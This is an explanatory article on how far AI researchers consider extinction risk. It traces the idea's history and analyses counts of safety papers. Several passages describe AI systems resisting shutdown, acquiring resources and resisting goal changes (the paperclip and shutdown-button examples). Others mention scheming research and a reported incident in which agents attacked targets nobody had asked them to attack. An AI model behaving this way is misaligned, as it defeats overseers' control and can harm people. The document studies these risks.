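# Existential attention in AI research: how far researchers consider the effect of their work on human survival

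## What it means for a researcher to consider existential impact

Existential attention is technical AI researchers' explicit consideration of how their own work affects the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. These researchers decide, one project at a time, what AI systems will be able to do and how well people will be able to control them. A researcher can do this for a whole career without asking how it affects human survival, because nothing in the ordinary work requires asking. For example, a researcher can write a good paper on a more accurate image classifier without considering the question.

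The difference is easy to see in robustness research, which looks for methods that keep an AI system working when conditions differ from those it learned in. In a 2020 interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, the mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the example of a car that learned to drive on dry roads and then encounters rain. A robust car adapts, or detects the change and pulls over. Suppose an engineer at a car company works on this to keep the company's cars from crashing. She may save many lives, but she has no existential attention because she never considers humanity's survival. A university researcher working on the same mathematics does have it if he also asks whether the method would hold up in far more capable systems, and whether it would mainly let companies deploy such systems sooner,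 even if he can't tell the answers.

A researcher can consider existential impact without thinking a disaster is likely. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines how AI research might bear on extinction without trying to show that extinction is probable. Critch said in the interview that he wanted readers who put the chance at 1% as much as readers who put it at 30%. Believing in the risk is not enough, however. Critch also described colleagues who told him that of course machines will replace humanity, and that building those machines is simply the field's job. They accept the risk but seem to have stopped asking whether their own choices could change it.

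### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "existential attention" seems to start with Critch and Nick Hay, who founded the start-up Encultured AI to build a platform for AI safety experiments. In a planning post of 8 August 2022, they listed technical areas that had begun to receive "what we call 'existential attention'", by which they meant professional AI researchers "thinking explicitly about the impact of their work on existential safety". Critch and Krueger had raised the idea two years earlier, when they asked how to steer technical research to be more attentive to humanity's long-term survival. The phrase has stayed rare, and Critch and Hay did not use it in Encultured AI's follow-up post three days later.

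Their list had four areas: making AI systems truthful and trustworthy, teaching them what people want, making their reasoning and decisions understandable to people (interpretability), and robustness together with risk management. In other areas, such as robotics for prosthetics and surgery, they saw plenty of AI research but little or no thought about extinction. They saw the same in fairness research, which they regarded as work on the health of society, a subject researchers rarely examine in terms of human survival.

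This sorting relies more on acquaintance than on measurement. In an appendix of examples, Encultured AI's founders mostly named individual researchers whose outlook they knew. They credited the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, with existential attention because many people involved seemed to them genuinely attentive to existential risk. That is looser than their own definition, which concerns what researchers think about the effect of their own work. An area can also have "begun to receive" existential attention when only a dozen of the thousands of people working in it pay any.

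Critch and Hay also wrote that the world would be better if at least 20% of AI researchers moved to the four areas. A researcher could move because interpretability is interesting, or because a company is hiring, without any change in existential attention.

### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", defined it to include both extinction and any other outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" humanity's potential. A totalitarian regime that lasted forever would qualify, even if billions of people lived under it.

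Critch and Krueger restrict the term to extinction because computer scientists can hold a more focused discussion about an outcome that is fairly definite and that nearly everyone wants to avoid. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that people argue much less about what extinction is than about which futures are as bad, although some cases remain hard, such as whether humanity would still exist if everyone became a computer upload. He also did not want people who work against, say, permanent totalitarianism to split over whether it is worse than extinction. He prefers a separate label, "societal scale risk", for very large harms that may or may not be as bad as extinction.

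Critch soon broadened his definition. In a November 2020 overview of research areas, he defined AI existential safety as preventing AI technology from posing risks to humanity that are morally comparable to extinction or worse, which is again close to Bostrom's view. The choice of definition affects who counts as having existential attention. Someone who studies facial recognition and worries that it could make a dictatorship permanent counts under the broad definition, but she counts under the narrow one only if she also thinks the dictatorship could end the species. In what follows, existential risk means extinction or a loss comparable to it, and existential safety means preventing AI technology from posing such risks. A survey or paper that uses a narrower meaning may get a different result.

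### Safety, alignment and ethics

Three neighbouring terms often stand in for existential safety, and each of them covers something else.

AI safety means getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size. Critch includes self-driving cars as well as superintelligent machines, and treats existential safety as an extreme special case. He told the Future of Life Institute that people worried about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism for that concern. As a result, he heard colleagues say that navigation for self-driving cars is "not really AI safety", which is baffling to anyone outside that group.

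The two goals are connected. Critch and Krueger held in 2020 that the AI systems then in use were too limited to threaten human existence, but they thought solutions to present safety problems could still matter later if they carry over to more capable systems. A technique that works today but fails on a stronger system could do harm by giving its users a false sense of security. Finding out which techniques carry over requires research, and the engineer who only needs this year's car to stay on the road has no particular reason to do it.

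AI alignment means getting an AI system to do, or to try to do, what a person or an institution wants. According to Critch, Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter brought the concept into AI research in a 2002 conference paper, and as far as he knows they did not have existential safety in mind. He thinks alignment is inadequate for existential safety because a society can come to serious harm even if each of its many AI systems serves its owner well. He compares this to pollution from cars. Each driver gets to work on time, but the harm from each car spreads thinly over everybody and adds up to a total nobody wanted. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger similarly argues that avoiding extinction is a common good, so nobody has a proper incentive to do enough to provide it, and that alignment does not fix this by itself. Someone who thinks the main danger is a powerful system that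 obeys no one will value alignment far more than Critch does. The definitions allow for that view, though under them alignment and existential safety are not synonyms.

AI ethics concerns the principles that AI developers and systems should follow, and harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Critch considers part of existential safety to be an ethical problem. He describes ethics as being about how a large number of agents with different aims can act together without ruining things for one another, and he expects large disasters to unfold through that sort of failure over years rather than suddenly, like a car crash. Critch and Krueger add that problems of fairness and accountability could come to affect human survival once AI systems have much more influence on the world.

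### Topic, motive and analysis

Attention is a state of mind, so anyone measuring it has to rely on outward signs, which come at three levels.

At the topic level, a researcher works on a subject that could bear on human survival. At the motive level, the researcher states that existential safety is a reason for doing the work. At the analysis level, the researcher explains in writing how the work might raise or lower existential risk: who would use the result, what they would do differently, and what could go wrong.

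Critch and Hay drew nearly the same distinctions in their Encultured AI appendix, and their examples show that a topic can have much research at one level and little at another. On cooperation among AI systems, computer scientists have long studied systems with several interacting agents, but most of that work is unconnected with extinction. A much smaller body of work had existential safety among its motives. In 2022, for example, Scott Emmons showed that agents with identical goals do not necessarily cooperate in a stable way, and found the instability in 36% or more of simple symmetric games. Critch and Hay could cite little technical work aimed directly at existential safety beyond lists of open problems. They also considered methods for letting people with conflicting values share control of one AI system. Economists and computer scientists had published on the mathematics of collective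 choice for years, but Critch and Hay wrote that research assessing whether such methods would reduce existential risk "basically doesn't exist".

Inferring a researcher's motive from their topic often fails. Shapiro and Shachter worked on alignment before anyone linked the word to extinction. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, tries to replace opaque models with ones that people can understand. Critch and Hay report from conversations that she is open to uses of her work for existential safety, but this is much weaker evidence of concern than if existential safety were a reason she did the work. The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found a great deal of safety research that addresses immediate, practical concerns with current systems, including work on interpretability and on robustness against deliberate attacks.

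A count of safety papers does not measure how many researchers think about extinction. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract, and identified 2,182 on AI safety. They recorded how central the safety concern was to each paper, which most counts do not, but they did not record whether the authors had extinction in mind. Only 28 of the 2,182 dealt mainly with subjects that Silva and Oduro associate with catastrophe, such as deceptive AI systems or biological weapons. That figure is not the number of papers with existential attention behind them, because an interpretability researcher may think about human survival every day and leave it out of the abstract.

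To test whether a paper goes beyond being motivated by existential risk and analyses it, Critch imagines reading it as someone who thinks such risk is ridiculous. If the paper still makes sense, it hasn't taken that step. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, "reads perfectly" this way, Critch told the Future of Life Institute. It discusses problems like a robot tipping over a vase, and the sceptic never has to consider anything stranger. He said much the same about an earlier agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who plainly wrote out of concern for all of humanity. Their agenda mentions that the stakes are high, but a random page could pass for a discussion of film recommendations or household robots.

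Critch meant this as a description, and even as praise, since work that reads this way fits easily into existing research. Critch and Krueger suggest that so much writing passes the test because most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to some smaller, more familiar problem. Authors write about the familiar problem since it is concrete. Critch and Krueger meant their own text to fail the test. They return to extinction throughout its hundred or so pages, so a reader who will not consider the idea cannot get far.

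The test detects whether a text depends on the idea of extinction. It can't detect what the authors thought about but left out, which may be a lot, since some people used "AI safety" as a euphemism. A single sentence about extinction in an introduction won't change the result much, because the sceptic can skip it without losing any of the argument. Such a sentence is evidence of a motive, but it counts as analysis only if the argument fails without it.

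### Attention and actual benefit

A researcher can reach all three levels and still do work that helps no one. Critch and Krueger chose twenty-nine research directions for their potential to improve existential safety, but they state that none is guaranteed to help, especially if people deploy the results carelessly or too early. They discuss possible side effects of each direction and say the document would have been nearly empty if they had included only directions without any.

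Robustness is again the clearest case of how researchers can consider existential risk without doing much to reduce it. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that extra research on how systems handle changed conditions is "not at all" differentially useful against existential risk, because companies like Uber and Google will pay for it anyway. He still recommended the field to people who care about extinction, as a place to earn a living while they learn to think about how a society withstands change. Such a person would have full existential attention, but by Critch's estimate their papers would contribute almost nothing. A few months later, Critch gave both this area and preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, yet in 2022 the Encultured AI list of areas that receive existential attention included close variants of both. He may have changed his mind in between, but the two judgements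 are compatible because the scores rate the effect of the research, while the list concerns what researchers think about.

If Critch is right, some of the most useful work for human survival comes from researchers who don't consider it at all. He rated fairness research well above robustness because he thought it shows companies and lawmakers that society can make demands of AI technology and have them met. Few fairness researchers have extinction in mind when they publish. Critch calls his scores entirely subjective.

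He objects to robustness research both for its commercial uses and because the people in it seldom reflect at length on society, which leaves the field "collectively blind" to the consequences of what it helps to build. Critch and Krueger suggest how such reflection could help. They concede that it is very difficult to forecast whether a given research direction will raise existential risk, but argue that researchers who stay mindful of the possibility may be able to change course as new capabilities appear.

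## How extinction risk became a subject for AI researchers

In a 1951 lecture, before artificial intelligence had a name, Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised a more specific worry in *Science* in 1960. He argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

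In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the idea is still central to the discussion. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

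*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, and the best-known writers on it were futurists. Vernor Vinge, who also wrote science fiction, warned in 1993 that runaway machine intelligence could end in the physical extinction of the human race. Ray Kurzweil expected such intelligence to arrive in 2045 and to turn out well. The astronomer Martin Rees, himself worried about humanity's prospects, put both men at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

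### From conjecture to technical problem

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. He originally wanted to build a safe advanced AI rather than warn people against building one. The institute later turned to the dangers such a system would pose, though Burden can't say exactly when.

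The main advance of that decade was a more precise way of arguing. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom assumed that an advanced AI system would choose the action with the highest expected value, meaning the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. From that assumption they could work out what a system would do.

In Bostrom's best-known example, a very capable system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It can make more by turning more of the Earth into a factory and by stopping anyone who might switch it off. Asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't obviously help, because the system can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting with every resource it can get. Steve Omohundro argued more generally that staying in operation, acquiring resources and resisting changes to one's goal help with almost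 any goal. Bostrom added that high intelligence is compatible with any goal, so nobody should rely on an intelligent machine to work out that it ought to be kind.

The same assumption also gave researchers problems they could write papers about. Nate Soares and colleagues studied a system with a shutdown button, a problem readers can follow without thinking about human extinction. If the system values being off too little, it will resist anyone who reaches for the button, and if it values being off too much, it will behave so badly that its overseers have to press it. Making it value being off and staying on equally also fails, because the system then has a reason to gamble and to force a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly.

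In 2008 and 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of the field. Its members were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control, but they favoured more research into how complex systems behave, to avoid surprises.

From 2012 researchers made neural networks much larger, and the results improved quickly, first in image recognition and then in games such as Go. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which collected the arguments about extinction risk in one book and won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Burden credits the progress in deep learning and the book together with drawing talent and money to the subject. Deep learning also showed researchers what an advanced system might look like, so they could begin to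 run experiments.

Criticism grew as more people took up the subject. The original argument assumed a sudden jump in capability, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a slightly worse version usually precedes any important technology. Eric Drexler, who worked at Bostrom's own institute, suggested that advanced AI might be many limited services instead of one general agent. Ben Garfinkel questioned the inference from "most possible designs are dangerous" to "the design people choose will be dangerous". For example, most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, but nobody builds aeroplanes that way. Burden thinks the case for existential risk is still plausible after these objections, and that they improved it.

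### Why technical papers left it out

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter referred to avoiding "potential pitfalls" but did not mention extinction.

The research agendas of those years also contained little about existential risk. Critch and Krueger list five: Soares and Fallenstein's for MIRI in 2014, the one by Stuart Russell and colleagues that accompanied the open letter, one led by Dario Amodei and another by Jessica Taylor, both in 2016, and one led by Jan Leike in 2018, which Krueger worked on. When Critch and Krueger wrote their own agenda in 2020, they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length.

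They suggest four reasons in their preface. Human survival concerns so many people, including people not yet born, that it is a difficult aim for any single researcher to pursue. Computer scientists did not customarily write about the harm their inventions could do. Authors could usually write about a smaller, more concrete problem instead. The public first encountered the idea of AI causing extinction in science fiction, and journalists kept borrowing from it, so some academics avoided the subject.

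In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues, in a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that computer scientists described only the expected benefits of their work. They compared this to doctors writing about what a treatment cures but never about its side effects. Andrew Critch told the Future of Life Institute that research funding had encouraged the habit for fifty years, because applicants who admitted that a project might make society worse would not get the grant. He saw a change between 2015 and 2020, when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began asking authors for impact statements. Even then, he said, researchers could barely bring themselves to admit that an algorithm might make court hearings racially biased.

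But that custom can't explain the five agendas, because they were about things going wrong. The appeal of a concrete, familiar problem and embarrassment about science fiction seem to explain them much better.

Researchers may also have said little about extinction because there was not yet much to discuss. Other researchers often told Critch that extinction was hardly a pressing concern when robots could not tie knots or fold laundry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues similarly about the 2023 proposals to pause AI development. He says models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so using the extra time to study their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Amodei was discussing a pause, not what belongs in a paper, and he had co-written a safety agenda seven years before those proposals,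 so he can't have thought that no useful work was possible. Still, some researchers may have considered the question of extinction and found nothing they could test.

### "AI safety" as the acceptable name

Around 2015 and 2016, researchers who worried about extinction began calling their work "AI safety". The term let them work with people who worried about car crashes, without either side having to persuade the other to share its concern. Critch calls making safety a normal topic a huge accomplishment, and he isn't sure the euphemism was a mistake, because before 2018 it was hard to raise bad outcomes of any kind.

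The new name, "AI safety", created confusion over whether the field included self-driving cars. It also changed the subject somewhat, because "safety" usually means preventing harm that happens at a particular place and time. The word poorly describes a slow loss of human control across many industries, which may never involve an identifiable accident.

The borrowed name also hid how seriously some authors took the matter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that when he began working on AI's risks around 2016, he faced a "haunting" question about whether to work in the field at all, and the lack of easy answers made it more urgent. Readers could not have inferred this from the research agenda he led that year.

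By 2020 the subject was easier to raise in person. When asked how people at NeurIPS reacted to talk of existential risk, Critch guessed that at least 30% granted that it might be real, up from a share that would have rounded to zero six years earlier. He said this was a rough impression, and it came from people polite enough to discuss the subject with him. The 30% includes people who said that things were moving fast and anything could happen, people who thought extinction inevitable, and people who wanted to prevent it. He put the last group in single digits. If he was even roughly right, acceptance of the risk had grown much faster than existential attention, since most of those who accepted it drew no conclusion about their own work.

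### A community outside the universities

Meanwhile, people who did think about extinction every day had built their own places to discuss it. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe these people as an epistemic community, a group held together by shared convictions and ways of producing knowledge. The paper traces the community through web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the members' moral convictions and claims to knowledge reinforce each other, so outsiders need to understand the culture to judge the claims.

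The AI safety community had a poor relationship with universities for a long time. Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, told the AI news outlet Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded the community as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* attributes part of the poor relationship to LessWrong, the forum where many alignment researchers publish first, and where technical posts appear beside posts on transhumanism. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, researchers need the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough to earn it.

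Many in the community saw little reason to go through peer review. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons he had heard from safety researchers outside academia: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. His complaint has some force, because machine-learning researchers of every kind now read each other's work before peer review. But skipping peer review also meant that much of the most explicit writing about extinction appeared where most AI researchers would never see it. A search of conference papers will therefore understate how much researchers had thought about extinction, though it will show fairly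 accurately how little of that thinking reached the profession.

Funding has also kept the group of researchers small. Many of the non-profit groups depend on donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI among its main concerns. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of the news outlet Transformer, which discloses this. Transformer's article quotes researchers who fear groupthink in studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden aims. The papers come mostly from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close-knit community that has argued that AI matching or surpassing humans could come soon. The critics see a parallel with the mistakes of ape-language researchers fifty years ago, and they want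 stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously.

Researchers who moved into companies got the computing power they had lacked, but they also had a different reason to keep quiet about danger. Transformer reports that from about 2022 firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. According to a former researcher there, claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If these anonymous accounts of one company are accurate, some researchers stopped writing about danger at about the time they were best placed to see it.

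University departments have since become more welcoming. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years.

### Saying it in public

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its introduction, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might make this easier. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing did not commit them to any particular action, so researchers could sign without changing their work.

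Talk of extinction risk did not become respectable everywhere. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He thinks they made a backlash inevitable by using off-putting language that recalled religion or science fiction, and by demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Critch and Krueger had named the association with science fiction as a deterrent four years before that backlash.

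In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

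The list had 1,224 names by the day after its release. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google. Leike signed too, so two of the five early agendas had their lead authors on the list. In statements to CNN, OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

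The open letter from frontier lab employees does not mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counts this omission among the reasons the letter worked, because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. A decade earlier, the term "AI safety" had also let people avoid committing to a particular view of the danger.

The comments beside the signatures show that people with different views signed the same wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines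 wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

The letter is mixed evidence of existential attention. Its signers, unlike the futurists, build the systems it concerns, and they took a public position on where their work might lead. But the letter contains no request for them to act individually. The reason they give is that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone. This is a larger version of Critch and Krueger's first explanation for researchers' earlier silence, that the problem is too big for one person to take on.

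On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. His posts, collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), claim that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers who express this fear in private phrase it more mildly for the press. Outsiders can't check what those researchers say in private, but others backed the warning openly. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

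Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which went further than the letter by asking for slower progress now. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

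Anthropic's CEO proposes that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, while Elon Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

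*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, is closer to an ordinary research paper. It recasts Good's conjecture as a question about the size of *r*, the returns to research effort once AI systems do all the research. Each improvement adds to the automated workforce, but further improvements get harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress fades. At exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates.

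Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range and no obstacles arose, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. The estimates rest on limited data, and obstacles may well arise. Chan and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration.

The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz, whose AAAI panel had been very doubtful about an intelligence explosion. Those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not show what those companies' policies are. All 22 ask governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways of steering and restraining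 an intelligence explosion, and to prepare society for one.

The paper mentions extinction as the extreme case of losing control. A reader who finds that idea absurd could still accept the argument for all three requests, because the risks of cyberattacks, engineered viruses and the concentration of power would be enough to support them. In this respect the paper is more like Amodei's 2016 agenda than like Critch and Krueger's.

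Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently begun to believe it might happen soon. 董 reported the post in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

In November Amodei proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. However, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that month that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Amodei argues that the risk depends on developers' choices, such as how carefully they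 train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and he objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

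## How much published research is about safety, and on which topics

Research papers are better evidence of what AI researchers work on than open letters, because a paper takes months to write and a letter takes a minute to sign. Silva and Oduro counted conference papers to test whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. Their data also show that little of the profession's published work explicitly addresses catastrophe.

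### Sorting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro collected the main-track papers (full papers, not workshop contributions or demonstrations) that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, supplied 76.5% of them. Three conferences on language processing supplied 21.1%, and three small ones on ethics and society 2.5%. They excluded 54 papers without a usable abstract, which left 69,290.

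Language models then sorted the papers in two passes. In the first, the low-cost model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro instructed the model to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, because the second pass could remove a wrongly included paper but could not recover a missed one. The first pass produced 3,172 safety candidates.

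In the second pass, a variant of the same model followed about 4,100 words of instructions to score how central safety was to each candidate paper: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to the paper's other goals, and 3 for the main goal. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers that scored 1, leaving 2,182.

Silva and Oduro define safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems. The dangers they have in mind are misalignment, misuse, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophe generally. This definition excludes most work on self-driving cars, for example. They count an attack on an image classifier as reliability research, but a similar attack on a chatbot as safety research. They usually count social bias in a chatbot as ethics. They treat interpretability more broadly, including studies of toy models if the results show something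 general about how models reason.

To check the labels, they had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both passes on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper should survive the first pass. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep it after the second. That sounds high, but most candidates pass, so two models answering at random in the same proportions would also agree often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

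κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.89 for the first pass but only 0.46 for centrality. Calculating back from 0.46 puts chance agreement at about 72%, and the models' actual agreement was a little under halfway from there to 100%. A statistic less sensitive to uneven label frequencies gives 0.79 for centrality, but Silva and Oduro still call it their weakest label.

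One of the two authors then reviewed 131 cases in which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's model in 96. The first pass did worst. In 18 of its 30 disputed cases, the study's model had kept a paper that the reviewer would have dropped, though the second pass is meant to remove such papers. On centrality, the reviewer agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases. Nobody looked for papers that both models got wrong. These checks support a large trend over several years, but they offer much less support for the number of papers on a small topic, which two or three mislabelled papers could double.

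### The jump between 2023 and 2024

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Their share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% (160 papers) to 4.0% (580 papers). The conferences nearly tripled in size over the six years, so the number of safety papers grew 38-fold but their share only about 13-fold. More than half of the period's safety papers appeared in 2025, when they also overtook ethics papers. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout.

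A second count found almost the same trend. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS but starts a year earlier and runs a year later. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 (0.3%), 101 in 2023 (1.5%), 370 in 2024 (4.2%) and 744 in 2025 (6.1%). It found 999 in 2026 (8.3%), before that year's NeurIPS had taken place. Both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly identical classes, so they probably share some mistakes, which makes their agreement less reassuring. But shared mistakes seem unlikely to explain a rise from 1.5% to 4.2% in a single year.

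It's less clear how much the jump reflects researchers' concerns. Silva and Oduro connect it with the field's move to large language models. As companies deployed chatbots, researchers had more reason to attack them, train them to behave and build safeguards around them. Some of the increase may also come from how safety is defined. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would be counted under reliability and then under safety, even if their concerns hadn't changed. Neither count separates these people from those who took up safety because they were worried about the risk.

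### What the safety papers study

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted. There were 761 papers on interpretability, 422 on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and 398 on alignment training (adjusting a model so that it behaves as people want).

Papers on the topics closest to the public warnings about catastrophe are very rare. Silva and Oduro found 14 on scheming and deception, 11 that test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and one on biological risk. They found two on control, which tries to keep a system from doing harm even if it is working against its operators. These 28 papers are 1.3% of the safety papers and about 0.04% of all 69,290 papers.

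| Main topic | Silva and Oduro: ten conferences, 2020–2025 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*: three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 657 |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 286 |
| Alignment training | 398 | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks) | 127 | 298 |
| Safeguards | 124 | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | 113 | 164 |
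| Agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal agent would reason) | 37 | 27 |
| Monitoring | 18 | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 34 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 55 |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |
| All safety papers, including topics not listed | 2,182 | 2,328 |

In the LessWrong count, the same four topics account for 101 papers, or 4.3% of the safety papers and 0.18% of all papers examined. Part of the difference presumably comes from 2026, which only that count includes. The rest must come from how the models sorted the papers, since the two counts cover nearly the same pool at the three conferences they share (12,319 and 12,249 papers in 2025). Papers on these topics are rare in both counts, but the 1.3% depends too much on the sorting to be treated as precise.

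The mix of topics has also changed. Interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking or constraining models grew quickly. Agent foundations, which includes problems like the shutdown button, stayed about the same size, with six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", but that is true only of its share, which fell from 17.6% to 0.6% as the rest of safety research grew.

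### Why 28 papers is not a count of motives

Concern about extinction may have motivated many more than these 28 papers, since authors often leave it out of their abstracts. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers don't mention any harm.

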